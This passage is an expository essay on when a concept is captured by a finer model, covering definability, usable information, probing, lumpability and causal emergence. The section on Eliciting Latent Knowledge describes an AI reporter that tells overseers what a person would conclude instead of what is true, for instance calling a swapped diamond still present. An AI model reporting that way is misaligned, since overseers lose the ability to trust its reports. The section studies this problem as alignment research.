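Now suppose there is also a rule that 3 loses, but still none for 4. The game passes again, since no cell contains both a win and a loss. But a function of h must treat 3 and 4 alike, so any function that recovers the loss for 3 also assigns a loss to 4, where the rules give no verdict. To test whether the model also preserves the gaps, we can treat "no verdict" as a third value and apply the original test. The first version of the game passes this stricter test, and the second fails.

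A finer model can also reveal a gap that nobody had noticed. The philosopher Hartry Field studied a famous case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newtonian physicists held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for every observer. In Einstein's special relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Proper mass, m₀, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass is the quantity that gives momentum when multiplied by velocity, and it grows with speed:

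m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light.

Field concluded that the Newtonian word "mass" partially referred, or in his term "partially denoted", both proper mass and relativistic mass, and did not determinately refer to either, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. At the speed of an airliner, the two quantities differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newtonian physicists did not have to choose between them in practice. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, a body with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms.

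On Field's account, a sentence is true if it is true under every candidate meaning and false if it is false under every one. "An anvil has more mass than a feather" is true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is neither true nor false, because it is true of relativistic mass and false of proper mass. "Mass is the same for every observer" is also neither, because it is true of proper mass and false of relativistic mass. The claim that both laws hold is false, because neither candidate satisfies both.

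Field used "denotational refinement" for a change in which a term stops partially denoting some of its candidates and keeps the rest. Physicists today usually mean proper mass by "mass", so the word has gone from two candidates to one. Denotational refinement narrows down which function of the states a word stands for, but it doesn't split groups of states as refining a partition does. Both kinds of mass can be recovered from the relativistic description of a moving body, but that description doesn't determine which one Newton meant.

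Field's later *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives a more everyday example. Before Newton, physicists did not distinguish mass from weight, and they applied "heavier than" almost entirely to things on the Earth's surface, where ranking by mass and ranking by weight nearly always agree. But a 3-kilogram block on the Moon has more mass than a 1-kilogram block on Earth and only about half the weight, so the old concept does not determine which block is heavier.

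One objection comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's view of scientific revolutions. Kuhn held that Einstein's concepts do not refer to the same physical things as the Newtonian concepts with the same names. He pointed out that Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einstein's can turn into energy. He thought it a mistake to treat the two as the same even at low speeds, where we can measure them in the same way. If Kuhn is right, the Newtonian word "mass" did not even partially denote either of Field's candidates.

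A defender of Field can reply that the Newtonian word would then have denoted nothing in the world as we now understand it, which would make it hard to explain how Newtonians said anything true about anvils and feathers, or why engineers can still rely on their calculations. Field's account can also accommodate Kuhn's point about conservation. In an isolated system, the sum of the parts' relativistic masses is constant because total energy is, but the sum of their proper masses can change. Conservation is therefore another law that holds for one candidate and not the other. This reply defends well the claim that Newtonians were talking about something real. It will not satisfy someone who thinks a concept's identity depends on the whole theory around it, because on that view even a function that matched every Newtonian measurement would be a different concept.

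## Why being definable is not enough

Philosophers and logicians often call a concept definable from a model when it passes the basic test. But if the model is detailed enough, every possible concept is definable from it, including concepts that play no part in the model. The argument has four steps:

1. A sufficiently fine model distinguishes every pair of states that a given human concept distinguishes.
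2. The concept is therefore a function of the model's state.
3. The same holds for every other way of sorting the states.
4. So definability can't tell us whether the model captures the concept or ignores it.

If a model makes every concept definable, it is not informative to learn that a particular concept is definable from it. A model that records the exact face of a die makes all 64 yes-or-no concepts definable, including "prime" and the arbitrary set {1,4,5}. A concept can include or leave out each of n states, so there are 2ⁿ concepts. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ concepts, a number with 309 digits. The variable h, which only sorts throws into low, middle and high, made just 8 of the 64 die concepts definable, so it was informative to learn that "at most 2" was one of them.

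A digital camera illustrates the fourth step. Suppose every photograph with a cat differs in at least one pixel from every photograph without one. Then "contains a cat" is a function of the pixels, even though no part of the camera works differently when a cat is in front of it.

### A scrambled model

Someone might reply that the camera does capture the concept, because the information is all there. Encryption makes this reply harder to accept.

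Suppose we write a model's complete state as a string of bits and encrypt it with a fixed secret key. If E is encryption and E⁻¹ is decryption, any concept f of the original state is also a function of the encrypted state, because f = (f∘E⁻¹)∘E. The encrypted state gives the same partition as the original, so the same 2ⁿ concepts are definable from it, each with zero conditional entropy. But if the cipher is good, someone without the key can do little better than guess whether any of these concepts applies.

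*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does. If the messages were encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public, an eavesdropper with unlimited computation could read them. Real eavesdroppers have limited computation, and the security of such ciphers depends on the unproven but widely held assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

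The example needs a fixed key. If the sender encrypted each message with a fresh random key of the same length as the message, the same encrypted string could stand for any message of that length. The concept would then not be a function of the encrypted state, and the basic test would correctly reject it.

### Most concepts have no short recipe

The encrypted model has a short procedure for testing each simple concept, which is to decrypt the state and then check, but only someone with the key can follow it. Most concepts have no short procedure at all, as Claude Shannon showed in 1949 by counting circuits.

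A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. With k input bits there are 2ᵏ states and 2^(2ᵏ) yes-or-no concepts. A gate can be one of 16 types, and each of its two inputs comes from one of the k input bits or s gates, so there are at most (16(k + s)²)ˢ ways to wire up s gates. For 100 input bits, there are about 2^(1.3 × 10³⁰) concepts but fewer than 2^(2 × 10²⁹) circuits with 10²⁷ gates, so nearly every concept needs more gates than that. In general, nearly all concepts need a number of gates that grows roughly as 2ᵏ/k.

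A similar count works for computer programs. A concept can be written as a string that lists its answer for every state. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

These counts describe the great majority of concepts, but the concepts people use aren't a random sample. A human brain can apply "tree" to what it sees, so that concept has a circuit of manageable size when the inputs are human sensations. We can't infer from the counts how large the circuit is when the inputs are another model's variables, and we can't expect a general method of proof to settle it either. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that every formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and can't prove that any particular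 string needs a program longer than that.

### Supervenience and Beth's theorem

Philosophers encountered the gap between a function and a usable recipe for it in debates about the mind. Donald Davidson's "Mental Events" (1970) claims that mental characteristics supervene on physical ones, meaning that two events can't be alike in every physical respect and differ in some mental respect. This is the refinement condition with all possible cases as the states. The paper also claims that no strict laws connect the mental to the physical.

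Jerry Fodor's "Special Sciences" (1974) makes a similar point about money. People have paid with strings of wampum, with banknotes and by signing cheques, and these payments have almost nothing physical in common. Kim later argued that every supervening property must have a matching physical property, because we can join all the relevant physical descriptions with "or". But such a list doesn't explain why everything on it obeys the same laws of economics. Philosophers debating supervenience therefore also ask for an explanation, which a function in the form of a list may not provide.

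In first-order logic, logicians can guarantee more than a list. This is the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", where "every" and "some" range over individual things. Suppose a first-order theory uses a word P, and any two structures that satisfy the theory and agree on everything else also agree on P. The theory then defines P implicitly. Evert Beth proved in 1953 that P must also have an explicit definition, a finite formula in the theory's other words that the theory proves equivalent to P.

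Beth's theorem requires agreement in every structure that satisfies the theory, including unintended infinite ones. Consider finite queues in which every second person wears a hat, starting with the second. In a short theory of these queues, the first person has no hat, and exactly one of any two neighbours has one. The order of a finite queue therefore determines who wears a hat, but no first-order formula about the order alone defines the hat-wearers in finite queues of every length. Beth's theorem doesn't apply because the theory also allows infinite queues. Some of these contain a stretch of people whom no chain of neighbours connects to the front, and the hats in that stretch can be assigned in two ways.

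Beth's theorem also puts no limit on the length of the formula. With a fixed number of on-off variables, an explicit formula always exists, but it may be little shorter than the list of cases.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman used a similar argument in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's theory of knowledge. As Demopoulos and Friedman explain, Russell had claimed in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that our knowledge of the external world is purely structural, meaning that we can know the pattern of relations among unobserved things but not what the things or the relations are.

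Suppose all we know is that some relation arranges three unobserved objects in a line. For any three objects a, b and c, the pairs (a,b), (b,c) and (a,c) form such a relation, because in logic any list of pairs counts as a relation. So we know only that there are at least three unobserved objects. Russell conceded this point in a letter to Newman.

The modern version concerns Ramsey sentences, which replace each theoretical term in a theory with "there is some relation such that". According to *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), such a sentence is true whenever the theory can fit the observations with the right number of unobserved objects, so structural realism is a form of anti-realism.

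Newman's argument extends the problem from single concepts to entire theories, because it allows any relation, whereas the definability argument allows any function. Others have used similar arguments to claim that a rock implements every computation, and Sutter and colleagues proved a related theorem about neural networks in 2025.

Some philosophers think Newman's objection proves less than it seems to. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, replies that Newman has not shown structural claims to be uninformative, and that they may be the most we can hope for. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other satisfy the theory, which tells us only how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure of the particular relations that actually hold, so our knowledge is far from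 trivial, although we still can't identify the objects. To apply the second reading to a concept and a finer model, we would have to say which functions count.

### Grue and natural properties

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) shows why it is hard to say which definable concepts support predictions. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those first examined in 2050 or later will be blue rather than green.

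Both "green" and "grue" are definable in a model that records colour and date of first examination, and the evidence so far fits both. We can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Suppose "bleen" describes things that are blue and first examined before 2050, or green and not first examined before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date. Goodman's example thus adds a problem about prediction, since we must choose which of the definable concepts to extend to new cases.

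David Lewis replied in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that some properties are more natural than others, whatever language we speak. A few, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and the longer another property's definition in terms of these, the less natural it is. Green is more natural than grue, and Newman's list of pairs is not a natural relation at all.

This repair restricts the vocabulary, so we need to know which vocabulary is right. Past observations of emeralds can't settle this, because they fit both words. The restriction may also exclude concepts we want to keep. The Chinese word *yù* groups jade with agate and turquoise because people carve all of them. A definition of *yù* in terms of mass and charge would be very long, and many groupings of stones that nobody cares about would have shorter definitions.

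### Short descriptions and limited computation

We could instead measure the length of the shortest program that computes the concept from the model's state. Finzi and colleagues note that changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, which is the same for every concept. But that constant can be larger than the combined length of the programs for "green" and "grue", so which concept has the shorter program can still depend on the language.

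A short program can also take impossibly long to run, such as one that breaks a cipher by trying every key until the text reads as English. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* raises the same problem for finding "what is actually true" inside an AI's model, as opposed to what people think is true. The post credits Collin Burns with the argument that a list of correct answers to questions beyond human ability, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis holds, could single out the truth in relatively few bits. But nobody has those answers, and working them out could take a tremendous amount of computation.

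Xu and colleagues therefore limit the computation directly. They choose a family V of predictors, each of which turns an observation x into probabilities for the values of Y. They then adapt the entropy formulas:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that predictors f in V can reach,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X), where ∅ means no observation.

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f assigns to the value of Y that occurs. The difference I_V is called V-information. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals the Shannon mutual information between X and Y.

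For the two fair coins, let a be 1 if the first shows heads and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for the second. Suppose the predictors in V can only convert a weighted sum of a and b into a probability that the coins differ. The best of them always gives one half, so the coins provide 0 bits of V-information about whether they differ, although Shannon's measure gives 1 bit. If we also compute the product ab and let the predictors use it, the V-information rises to 1 bit, because the coins differ exactly when the weighted sum a + b − 2ab equals 1. Unlike Shannon's measure, V-information can increase when we process data, which is why decrypting a message makes it more useful.

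This repair requires someone to choose V, and the original problem returns if V is too broad. Decryption with a fixed key is fast, so if V contains every fast program, it contains a decryption program with the key written into it, and the encrypted model gets a full score. Cryptographers avoid this by fixing the attacker's program before drawing the key at random.

Finzi and colleagues treat pseudorandom generators in the same way. A generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits, so the string's Shannon entropy is only k bits. But if secure generators exist, the string's entropy is nearly n bits for an observer whose computing time can grow only as a fixed power of the string's length. This observer can find almost no structure in the string, although a short program produced it.

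### The dispute over probes

Researchers who study neural networks train probes, which are small models that predict some property from a network's internal values. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, for example, that may not mean the network represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the internal values lose no information about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

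Their remedy was a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by memorizing which word had which tag. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on random tags from its accuracy on real parts of speech and called the difference selectivity. These are their results, in percentages and percentage points, for the first layer of the language model ELMo:

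| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighted sums only) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the 1,000-unit probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe is nearly as accurate on tags that have nothing to do with grammar.

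*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) takes the opposite view, that to measure how much information the internal values contain, we should use the most accurate probe we can train, however complex. But the paper also argues that the language model BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different internal values, so these values contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Even a perfect probe would therefore teach us only about language, not about BERT. This is the definability argument applied to a neural network. The paper concludes that researchers should work on defining "ease of extraction" instead.

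Their experiments support that conclusion. In theory, BERT's values contain at least as much information about parts of speech as a table with one entry per word. Yet in six of the eleven languages they tested, their probes extracted slightly less from BERT than from such a table, because the probes had limited training data.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) replied in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that Hewitt and Liang were right to separate what a network represents from what a probe learns. They also found that the two teams' control methods have the same errors, apart from irrelevant terms, and usually favour the same probes. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers can game accuracy or simplicity when either is the only goal, and should consider the trade-off between them.

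A network can also seem to lack a concept because researchers tested for a slightly different one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99 per cent of the time. Given whose turn it is, each concept can be defined from the other, much as green and grue can given the date. The survey adds that even a simple, accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept to produce its output.

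### Two reporters with the same answers

Probes are trained on correct answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, considered cases where people can't supply such answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

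Suppose the predictor's variables record what is at each point in space, while people describe the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The human concept is a simple function of the predictor's variables, computed by finding the diamond's position and checking which description covers it. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that applies such functions the direct translator. Their other reporter, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and computes what a person would conclude from them.

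People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. In those cases the translator and the simulator give the same answers, so training does not favor the translator. When a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. If people make mistakes in the training answers, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

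Both reporters are functions of the predictor's state, so definability doesn't distinguish them. If the training answers cover m of the predictor's n states, 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ yes-or-no functions of the state fit all those answers. This is Goodman's problem, with the training cases in place of the emeralds examined so far.

Preferring simple or fast reporters may not help either, because simulating people's reasoning could be easier than translating the predictor's state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, since a plain simulator's answers might vary less. But a reporter could simulate a person and use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations the person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without translating it, and it would still be simpler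 and faster than the translator whenever the plain simulator is.

*Some thoughts on human abstractions* gives a reason to expect the wrong concept to be more prominent. People recognize trees by a process that a good enough fake can fool. To predict what people will say or do, an AI needs a model of that process more than it needs the concept of a real tree. The author is more hopeful about concepts that are also useful in the AI's own model of the world, or easy to compute from it, but expects that model to diverge further from ours as AI systems become more capable.

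### Failure is still decisive

These arguments concern concepts that pass the basic test. If a concept fails it, none of the repairs can help. For example, if the predictor's internal state is the same whether the diamond is real or fake, every reporter must give the same answer in both cases, however much computation or training data it has.

Christiano and colleagues rely on this necessary condition when they describe the problem. If the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in the predictor's internal state. The argument works only if the predictor distinguishes tampering from a genuine picture. A fake that never affects any observation might leave no trace in the predictor's state.

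A failed probe, however, does not show that a concept is not definable, because a different kind of probe may do better. Lee and colleagues cite work by White and colleagues in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. To show that a concept is not definable, we need two states that have the same internal values but differ in the concept. Such pairs will be rare in networks like BERT when the input determines the concept, because different inputs almost always produce different internal values. They are more likely when the input leaves out what the concept depends on, as when a diamond and a piece of glass look the same on camera.

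## Coarse-grainings that predict their own future

A concept can pass the basic test without predicting its own future, as "hot" does in the coffee example. A stricter criterion is that once we know a concept's present value, the finer model adds nothing to our forecast of its later values. Mathematicians have an exact version of this criterion for a simple kind of random process.

### Lumpable partitions

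A Markov chain moves between states in steps, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. In this example, each row gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each of the others or staying in it.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| State 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A partition is strongly lumpable if any two states in the same cell have the same total probability of moving to each cell. In symbols, if s and t share a cell, then for every cell C,

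Σ P(u | s) = Σ P(u | t), summing over the states u in C.

The concept "state 1 or not" has the cells {1} and {2,3}. States 2 and 3 both move to state 1 with probability 0.2, so the partition is lumpable and the concept is itself a Markov chain. This chain stays in "state 1" with probability 0.5 and returns to it from "not state 1" with probability 0.2. States 2 and 3 differ in how often they move to each other, but that doesn't affect these probabilities.

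"State 3 or not" is equally recoverable, but it is not lumpable, because states 1 and 2 share a cell but move to state 3 with different probabilities, 0.2 and 0.4. Someone who sees only whether the chain is in state 3 can therefore improve a forecast by remembering the past. If the chain has been running for a long time and is not in state 3 now, its chance of moving there next is about 0.34 if it was in state 3 one step ago, because it is then probably in state 2, and about 0.30 if it was not.

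Three states have five partitions, and three of them are lumpable for this chain: "state 1 or not", the finest partition and the partition with a single cell. The last two are lumpable for every chain. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes that larger chains can have several lumpable partitions. Lumpability therefore doesn't determine a single correct level of detail.

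### Forecasts that depend on the starting point

A partition is strongly lumpable if it gives a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution. It is weakly lumpable if it gives a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution.

A hypothetical machine displays heads or tails and updates its display every second. It tosses a fair coin one step ahead and stores the result, so its state consists of the face on display and the face it will display next. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses a four-state chain with the same probabilities. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the display behaves like a fair coin, and past faces don't help predict the next one. The display is therefore weakly lumpable. It is not strongly lumpable, because the stored result, which the display doesn't show, determines the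 next face.

In this machine, past displays give no information about the stored face. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) calls this exact lumping and describes it as the opposite extreme from strong lumping. Exact lumping works because the observer never learns which state within the cell is the actual one, whereas strong lumping works because knowing the state wouldn't change the observer's predictions of future cells.

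A finer model can therefore be very useful even when a concept is weakly lumpable. In the coin machine, knowing the stored face improves the forecast by one bit per step. In the three-state chain, the concept "state 3 or not" is not a Markov chain in the long run, yet knowing the exact state adds only about 0.02 bits per step to a forecast based on the concept's present value. Weak lumpability is also fragile, because the usual forecast would be wrong if someone set the stored face.

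### Bisimulation and partition refinement

Computer scientists arrived at the same condition by asking when two states of a program behave alike. Two states are bisimilar if they share a cell in some partition where states in the same cell look the same to an observer and, for every available action, have the same total probability of moving to each cell. When there are no actions to choose between, this is strong lumpability with the added requirement that states in the same cell look the same to the observer. *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* (2026) lists bisimulation, aggregation, projection and collapsing among the terms that the literature associates with lumping.

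The partition-refinement algorithm finds the coarsest partition that keeps a chosen concept and in which the current block determines the probabilities of the next block. Suppose a machine has three parts and stops when all three are worn. Each day, every unworn part has a 10 per cent chance of wearing out, and two parts never wear out on the same day. The machine has eight states, one for each combination of worn parts, and the concept to keep is whether the machine has stopped.

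1. Start with the distinctions that must be kept. Here these give one cell with the single stopped state and another with the seven running states.
2. Split any cell whose members have different probabilities of moving to some cell. Three of the running states have two worn parts and a 10 per cent chance of stopping tomorrow. The other four have no chance, so the cell splits into three and four.
3. Check again, because a new cell can reveal new differences. Among those four states, the three with one worn part have a 20 per cent chance of moving to the two-worn cell, and the state with no worn parts has none. They split into three and one.
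4. Stop when no cell contains states that behave differently. That is the case now.

The four remaining cells correspond to zero, one, two and three worn parts. The algorithm has found the concept needed to forecast a stop, the number of worn parts, without being given it. Eight states have 4,140 partitions, but each split adds at least one cell, so the algorithm needs at most seven splits. John Hopcroft published a fast version in 1971 for simplifying finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states in response to input symbols.

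The result is the coarsest adequate partition because every adequate partition refines it. Let Q be any lumpable partition that keeps the required distinctions. At the start, every cell of Q lies inside one of the algorithm's cells. Suppose this is still true at some later stage. Two states in the same cell of Q have equal probabilities of moving to each cell of Q. The algorithm's cells are unions of cells of Q, so by addition the two states also have equal probabilities of moving to each of the algorithm's cells. The next step therefore does not separate them, and Q still refines the partition when the algorithm stops.

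The outcome depends on the starting distinctions. If we start from "is the left part worn?", no split is needed, because every state with an unworn left part has the same 10 per cent chance of that part wearing out. If we start with no distinctions, all eight states are in one cell, and each has probability 1 of staying there. The algorithm stops immediately and returns a concept that is true of every state. This partition predicts its own future perfectly but is useless, so self-prediction can't be the only requirement.

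The algorithm can also be too strict. If the three parts wear out at rates of 10, 10.1 and 10.2 per cent, it separates all eight states, although counting worn parts would still give excellent forecasts. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out that exact methods find nothing to merge when no two situations are exactly alike, and studies the effects of merging states that are only similar.

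### State abstraction in decision problems

A decision-maker may not need to predict everything. In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the reward and the probabilities for the next state. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) ordered five conditions for merging states from strictest to loosest, so that each implies the next.

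| Condition | What merged states must share | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | For every action, the reward and the total probability of moving to each cell | The one-step model of rewards and cells |
| Q^π-irrelevance | The long-run reward from every action, under every policy that treats merged states alike | The value of every such policy |
| Q*-irrelevance | The long-run reward from every action, if all later choices are optimal | The value of every action under optimal play |
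| a*-irrelevance | A best action and its long-run reward | The best action and its value |
| π*-irrelevance | A best action | The best action only |

Model-irrelevance is bisimulation in which states with different rewards can't be merged. A policy that is optimal in the coarse model is also optimal in the fine-grained one under any of the first four conditions, but not necessarily under the fifth.

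Suppose you can take 6 coins now or walk to one of two rooms. In each room the best action is to open the chest, which contains 10 coins in room A and nothing in room B. Since the rooms share a best action, π*-irrelevance lets us merge them. If we then plan with the average of the two chests, the merged room is worth 5 coins, so we take the 6 and miss the 10. The stricter a*-irrelevance keeps the rooms separate because their best actions earn different amounts.

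The looser conditions allow partitions with fewer cells, but they tie the concept to one set of rewards. They also let us merge states with quite different futures, provided the rewards are the same. A concept can therefore guide action well in one task even if its current cell doesn't predict its next one, and it may fail when the task changes.

### What makes something a macrostate

Physicists choose their starting distinctions when they describe a gas by its pressure and volume. Each combination of values picks out a macrostate, a set of many exact molecular arrangements. Shalizi and Moore argue in *What Is a Macrostate?* that macrostates partly belong to the gas and partly reflect which instruments people have. In their account, people choose which quantities to observe and predict, and the system's dynamics then determine the coarsest refinement of those observations that evolves as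 a Markov process. The cells of that refinement are the macrostates.

One way to build macrostates is to group two histories of observations together when they give the same probabilities for everything the observer might see later. These groups are called causal states, and they form the coarsest grouping of histories that loses no predictive information.

Comparing the causal states with the original observations can show that a single observation lacks information needed to predict the future. If we record only the position of a particle moving at a constant but unknown velocity, we need two readings to predict the third. If we also record its velocity, the present position and velocity are enough. Similarly, a magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on past fields, but we can replace that history with the magnet's present magnetization.

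The comparison can also show that the observations contain too much detail. In some liquid crystals, rod-shaped molecules line up in a common direction, and turning a molecule end to end makes no physical difference. An observer who recorded which end pointed up would be recording pure chance, so Shalizi and Moore would merge the two readings.

They conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions", though each question has a definite answer. Their account does not explain why some answers recur. Temperature, for example, is a good variable for almost every material, even those with very different microscopic physics, and they say that to their knowledge nobody can explain why.

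### Three kinds of closure

Causal states depend on what past observations reveal, while partition refinement uses the exact present state, so the two can give very different results. In the coin machine, every history of displayed faces gives the same forecast, so there is only one causal state. Partition refinement starting from the display separates all four states of the machine, because the stored face affects later displays.

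Rosas and colleagues turn this comparison into a test. They group the histories of a coarse process by what they predict about its own future. They then group the histories of the fine-grained process by what those predict about the same coarse future. From these groupings they define three properties:

- **Informational closure.** The fine-grained history adds no information about the coarse future to what the coarse history already gives.
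- **Causal closure.** The two groupings match one to one, so every fine-grained distinction that matters to the coarse future is visible in the coarse history.
- **Computational closure.** The coarse process's causal states are a function of the fine-grained process's causal states.

They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If the coarse value depends only on the present fine-grained state, either one also implies computational closure. The coin machine shows that the converse is false. Its display has only one causal state, which is trivially a function of anything, so the display is computationally closed. But it is not informationally closed, because the stored face adds a bit of information about the next display.

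Strong lumpability implies informational closure under standard conditions on the chain, but closure is more lenient because it allows memory. Take the four seasons, and count spring and summer as warm and autumn and winter as cold. This partition is not lumpable, since spring leads to a warm season and summer to a cold one. But the last two values identify the current season (two warm seasons in a row mean that it is now summer), so the warm-cold description predicts itself perfectly with one step of memory.

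One of their examples is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which on-off neurons settle into stored patterns. Each neuron's chance of switching on depends only on how closely the whole network currently matches each pattern. Future matches can therefore be predicted from the current ones, and following individual neurons would not improve the forecast.

Closure is also too easy to satisfy in some cases. If part of a system is pure noise, independent of its own past and everything else, a description of the noise alone is informationally closed because nothing helps predict it. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by counting processes with equivalent causal states as the same computation, which groups the noise with the constant concept. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) raises a related objection to consistency requirements, which are satisfied even when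 all states are merged into one.

Rosas and colleagues say that their causal closure supports claims about what would happen under intervention only if the fine-grained model includes everything relevant. Otherwise, it describes only the best available forecast. They also warn that the groupings are hard to estimate from data for large systems.

### Causal emergence as a rival rule

All these methods begin with a concept someone wants to keep. In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed instead to choose the scale with the highest effective information. A system's effective information is the number of bits its current state gives about its next state when the current state is set to each possible state with equal probability. They call it causal emergence when a coarse description has higher effective information than the fine-grained one.

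In one four-state chain, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 always leads to itself. The chain's effective information, which is how much the present state tells us about the next when all states are equally likely, is about 0.81 bits. Merging the first three states gives a coarse chain with two cells, each of which always leads to itself. With the two cells equally likely, the coarse chain has an effective information of 1 bit, which is higher than that of the original chain.

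The main criticism is that treating the states as "equally likely" at each level changes the distribution. The first three states together have probability 3/4 in the fine-grained calculation, but their cell has probability 1/2 in the coarse one. If we keep it at 3/4, the coarse chain also gives 0.81 bits, so the entire gain comes from changing the distribution. In general, merging states can never increase the information between present and future if the distribution over exact states is fixed. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with a version of this objection. It replies that the gain still appears for individual transitions under the observed distribution, and in every other combination of measure and distribution that it tested.

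*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) also defends the distribution on the grounds that nature may itself intervene on a system with statistical regularity, so an experimenter need not invent it. This is fair, but it supports using whatever distribution nature supplies, which may not weight the states at each scale equally. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports Dewhurst's philosophical criticism that the theory describes a kind of explanation and does not establish that large-scale things have new causal powers.

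Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges that the first version relied too heavily on effective information and identified only one scale per system. The new version considers a path of successively coarser partitions, discarding any whose dynamics are inconsistent with the fine-grained model, and credits each scale with whatever it adds to a new score. One form of this score combines determinism (how certain the next state is, given the present one) with specificity (how far different states lead to different effects):

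score = determinism + specificity − 1.

For the four-state chain, the score is 0.41. It rises to 0.58 when we merge states 1 and 2, and to 1 when we add state 3 to the merged pair, so the second merger contributes more than the first. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) extends the method from a path to a lattice of partitions.

Hoel still assigns equal probability to the states at each scale, but the new score depends less on that choice. With the merged cell fixed at probability 3/4, the score still rises from 0.41 to 0.81. The score is effectively the number of bits divided by the most that a system with that many states could carry. The coarse chain carries the same number of bits with fewer states, so it uses more of its capacity.

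The score also doesn't depend on which question the coarse-graining is meant to answer. For this chain, the scale with the best score merges states 1, 2 and 3, so it can't be used to tell whether the chain is in state 1. Partition refinement that starts by separating state 1 from the rest stops at three cells, {1}, {2,3} and {4}. These preserve that distinction, and the current cell is enough to predict future cells.

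## Coarse-grainings that keep causal effects

A concept that predicts its own future is enough to forecast a system, but to change the system you also need to know what happens when you act on the concept.

### Total cholesterol

Blood carries most of its cholesterol in two forms, LDL and HDL. If we treat total cholesterol as the sum of the two, it is a function of them and passes the basic test. Suppose a person's risk score for heart disease is

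risk = 2 × LDL − HDL + other influences.

These coefficients are invented. Whether HDL really protects the heart is a medical question, and nothing below depends on the answer.

Diet A raises LDL by 10 units, and diet B raises HDL by 10 units. Both raise total cholesterol by 10 units, but diet A adds 20 points to the risk score and diet B subtracts 10. So a 10-unit rise in total cholesterol has no single effect on the risk score.

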